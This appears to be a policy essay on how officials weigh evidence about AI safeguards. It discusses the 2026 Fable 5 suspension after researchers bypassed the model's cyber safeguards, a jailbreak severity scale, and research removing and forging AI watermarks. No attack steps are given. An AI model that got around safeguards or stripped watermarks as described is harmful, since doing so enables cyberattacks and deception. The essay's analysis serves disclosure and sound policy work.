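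*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) is the closest experiment to this question. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Each email presented AI as either an ethical issue or a matter of technological competition, and contained a story, expert information, or only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

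Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Both figures are relative increases, so if 5% of offices had responded to the background email, for example, 6.4% would have responded to expert information and 6.7% to a story.

In a plain-language account excerpted by The Living Library, the researchers call stories "at least as persuasive as expert information", but they measured clicks, which can show that a reader was interested but not that the reader was persuaded. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. An account of one embarrassing jailbreak might get a legislator's attention as easily as a table of test results, but the experiment doesn't show what the legislator would conclude from it.

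A study summarized by PoliSciData tested whether state legislators take up issues after voters, members of Congress or regional media do. It found that regional media had a moderate effect on which issues legislators emphasized. Like the study discussed above, it did not measure beliefs about how well a defense works, and perhaps no published study has done so for officials.

There is better evidence on what officials do with a finding once they have it. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 local government employees pairs of imaginary programs and asked which, if any, they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of each program and its evaluation.

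| Difference between programs | Increase in chance of recommendation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favorable instead of unfavorable politics | 8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomized experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 (could be chance) |

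Successful replication made little difference unless the second study found a larger effect. Participants also rated the evidence for programs with large effects as more rigorous, although the researchers had assigned effects and methods independently. A program with a large effect was over ten percentage points more likely to be recommended when the effect was presented as a percentage change than as a difference in percentage points. Anthropic's 2025 test could be described as 95% fewer successful jailbreaks or as a drop of 81.6 percentage points in the jailbreak success rate, and the first would probably impress officials more.

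Applying these findings to AI defenses is an extrapolation. The programs concerned housing, criminal justice and employee wellbeing, fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, and only 2.5% of participants were elected officials. Still, if officials read about AI defenses the way they read about housing programs, they would give a high blocking rate a lot of weight and discount it only a little for coming from a static test.

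In *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, Nellis, Dunning and colleagues tested whether policy practitioners give more weight to several studies than to one. The 55 participants, about a fifth of them government employees, attended an event in Washington on whether information about politicians changes how people vote. They heard talks, in random order, on a single study that found no effect, a pooled analysis of five such studies, an outside study with a large effect, and an unrelated project. After each talk, they predicted the result of a study they hadn't seen.

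Compared with the unrelated talk, the pooled analysis significantly changed four of six measures and the single study changed none. But when compared directly, the two differed significantly on only one measure, how much money participants would give such a program. Each comparison had fewer than 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences. Nellis and colleagues saw no sign that large effects captivated the participants, but the outside study moved predictions about voting more than the pooled analysis did, and away from the right answer.

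*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that people changed their beliefs more in response to good news and paid little attention to confidence intervals. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) found that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials changed their beliefs when told about research. But these changes may not affect decisions, since On Think Tanks' *What is the evidence that evaluations inform policy?* reports that framing results positively or negatively made no significant difference to later government spending.

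Nakajima found that research had large and lasting effects on education officials' beliefs only when it came with a brief, accessible explanation of how researchers had produced the evidence. A sentence on who attacked a defense, and for how long, might therefore help officials remember a claim about the defense as well as make the claim accurate.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

One recent decision involved several of these routes. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a Mythos model because of its skill at finding flaws in software. On June 9, it released a later model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards meant to keep people from using the most dangerous of those skills. It also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to selected partners for defensive security work.

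In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards had to "stand up to sustained and sophisticated attempts to bypass them". It also acknowledged that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. CyberScoop reported the company's statement that 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

Bloomberg's headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) implied that the model lacked cyber capabilities, when it still had them and safeguards were supposed to block their use. The article ran on Bloomberg's news service for people who work in or with government, so officials may well have seen it, but there is no evidence that any of them relied on it.

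Within days, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without details.

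On June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export license. The order covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

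### Four accounts of one bypass

The parties disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and each had interests or ties that bear on its account.

| Party | Position on the bypass | Interest or connection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Narrow, and useful only for things that weaker models can also do | Sells the model |
| The administration | Serious, because it opened a way to a cyberweapon | Already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use |
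| Amazon | No public details | Investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers |
| Katie Moussouris, security expert | Ordinary defensive work, and no reason for export controls | Reviewed the findings at Anthropic's request; runs a security company |

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. It wrote that applying this standard for recalls would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers. It later reported that eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw at issue.

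David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account in a post covered by Tom's Hardware in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

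Moussouris seems to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's findings before the export controls became public. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model less useful to defenders. She denied that it was a bypass, although Anthropic used that word. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. The signatories argued that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

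The administration's case doesn't depend on the particular flaws that Amazon found. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a narrow bypass of the safeguards is worrying because there may also be broader ones, which would give access to a far more capable model. The decision on whether to withdraw Fable therefore depended on how well a narrow bypass predicts a broad one.

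The evidence about the safeguards is mixed. Anthropic and Moussouris stressed that the method was simple, but that also counts against the safeguards, since long testing before release had apparently left an easy way past them. Outside experts had also once found universal jailbreaks that one of Anthropic's bounty programs missed, which is another reason for caution. In the safeguards' favor, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable by June 30, and the known bypass added little to what attackers could already do.

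Accounts of the government's part in the release also differ, and both come from Anthropic's side. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had known about the release and not objected. A person close to the company, quoted by the Miami Herald, made the much stronger claim that the government had helped test the model and approved it.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware cited a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether hostility toward the company had played a part, and Sacks denied that it had.

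The evidence that reached the officials who made the decision is also disputed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. In July, Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to.

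Expert advice had less influence, at least at first, and distrust of the expert may have kept officials from weighing the evidence. Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But an unnamed source told Axios, in remarks that Kahn also reported, that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have inflamed the dispute.

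In issuing the order, officials treated one narrow failure as grounds for withdrawing a model, which is the opposite of being falsely reassured. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident". The strong reaction could mean that officials had expected full protection, and the demand for a patch does suggest that some of them thought of a safeguard as either working or broken. But nothing found so far shows that they got this idea from the press. Anthropic had said publicly that perfect resistance was unlikely, and by June 12 some news stories were already reporting that a different researcher had got past Fable's filters.

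The one traceable effect of news coverage on policymakers was to give the four members of Congress a reason to ask for better evidence. They cited public reporting when they asked the department whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models and which technical evaluations the order was based on.

### How others reported the 99% figure

The government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. They added that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to get this permission. The Commerce Department removed the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

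In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a new classifier and wrote that it blocks, "in over 99% of cases", the particular technique Amazon had reported. The post carefully limits the figure to that technique and repeats that no model is likely to be fully robust. Anthropic also disclosed that the classifier would flag harmless coding requests more often.

The post doesn't give the number of attempts behind the figure, or explain how much the testers varied the technique. If 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty would be

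$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 40\%$$

Anthropic wrote in a post that in the few cases where the filter fails, the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, even repeated failures would matter little, but the post gives no separate figure for how often these answers lack the necessary detail.

In the passages that reporters quoted, official statements left out the number and did not describe how well the new filter works. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter as saying that a license is "no longer required". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring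 the controls back. On X, he wrote of the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Most headlines announced only that the controls were gone, and the stories gave different reasons. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* credited additional safeguards, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* credited security commitments. For Reuters, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman wrote that the new safeguard "blocks the behavior described in the report". That phrase comes almost word for word from Anthropic's post, where the 99% figure comes right after it. Without the figure, the claim sounds absolute, though the Reuters story also quotes the company's warning that full robustness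 was "probably impossible". Poireault's article included the figure and specified that it applied to only one technique.

The figure mostly disappeared from news coverage, perhaps because journalists found the clash between Anthropic and the White House more interesting than the filter. It didn't turn into a claim that Fable blocks 99% of jailbreaks, though the earlier examples of press releases and aggregators might suggest it would.

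A different sentence in the post is more likely to reassure an official. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a company's account of a government body's opinion, and it gives no success rate or description of the attacks. It is surprising because the old safeguards were in place when CAISI's own department restricted the model. Both judgments could be right, since a filter can be very strong and still not strong enough for a particularly dangerous model. But a legislator learns much less from "extraordinarily strong" than from "over 99%" of attempts with one technique.

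If Moussouris meant that Anthropic couldn't block the behavior, she was wrong, but she had expected that blocking it would slow down defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense, and that Fable now passes some of that work to a weaker model. The rate of blocked attacks doesn't measure this effect on defenders.

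### A common scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute came from the word "jailbreak", which covers narrow tricks and universal methods alike. After the controls ended, Anthropic published the draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four criteria determine the score:

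| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or skill is needed to turn it into a working attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance if developers have no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

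That last rule would probably have settled the Fable case in Anthropic's favor. If weaker public models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero, and the finding that led to the model being taken offline would have been rated informational, however simple or easy to discover the bypass was. The administration could have accepted the scale and still disputed the score, because it saw the bypass as a step toward what Mythos could do. With a shared scale, both sides would have known which question they needed to test, though they would still have disagreed.

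Scoring jailbreaks against existing tools also means that the same jailbreak scores lower as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that helps a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have scored high then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for a known flaw. But if all the leading models become better at attacking software, a jailbreak of any one of them will look less serious even as the total danger grows.

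0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a different scale from Anthropic's. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and gives 40% of the weight to how many companies and models a technique affects. A method that works on every company's models therefore scores higher, not lower, on that part of the scale. Officials comparing two scores would need to know which scale each came from.

A scale helps only if someone also reports the jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's new reporting program for Fable because researchers can take part without signing a secrecy agreement and can publish after coordinating the timing with the company. But the program pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, and most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

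The scale grades individual attacks, so it would mainly reduce undue alarm when an official hears that someone has broken a model. It would not help an official who hears that a defense blocks 95% of attacks, because judging that claim requires a description of the attackers the defense withstood.

### Watermarks in law and policy

Watermarking is an example of a safeguard that became policy before its robustness was settled. An AI watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets software recognize the output as machine-made. It helps only if the pattern is still there when someone checks, because it doesn't stop a model from producing anything.

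In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. For audio and visual content, they promised "robust provenance, watermarking, or both", where provenance means a record of a file's origin. The White House's fact sheet widened this claim, as a university press release can, by leaving out the limit to audio and visual content. It described robust mechanisms to ensure that users know when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system".

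The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by making marking a legal duty and by covering text. Providers must make synthetic content detectable by machine, using methods that are effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Someone therefore has to decide how much robustness is feasible, and marking methods have not done well in tests against determined attackers.

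In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues defeated four schemes that hide a pattern in an image's pixels. They posted the first version of the paper in June 2023, a month before the White House commitments. They suggested that watermarks tied to an image's content might be harder to remove. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little loss of image quality. For text, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, spent less than $50 to learn how to remove or forge the watermarks of leading schemes, with an average success rate above 80%. Forgery is arguably worse than removal, because it can make a person's own writing look machine-made.

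Despite these results, watermarks still have some value as labels, because most people who share an AI-generated picture won't try to remove them. But the people officials worry about most, such as those who spread fake recordings before an election, have the strongest reason to remove them. They can also use an open-weight model and turn the watermark off. A rule that relies on watermarks is therefore better suited to labeling ordinary content than to catching deception.

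Nobody has shown that news stories persuaded officials to adopt watermarking. Companies were in direct contact with the White House about the commitments, so press coverage may have had little influence.

### What the International AI Safety Report tells governments

Governments can also turn to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was written for them. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the report, which was published in February 2026. According to the report, safeguards are improving and attacks meant to produce harmful output have become harder, but users can still sometimes get such output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The report describes layering several safeguards as a way to make systems more robust, and it warns that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models.

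This is close to what the re-tests found, and it doesn't include a single percentage that officials could mistake for a guarantee. The experts also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before the evidence is in may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The experts make no specific policy recommendations, so governments still have to decide what a safeguard must withstand before a company can rely on it.
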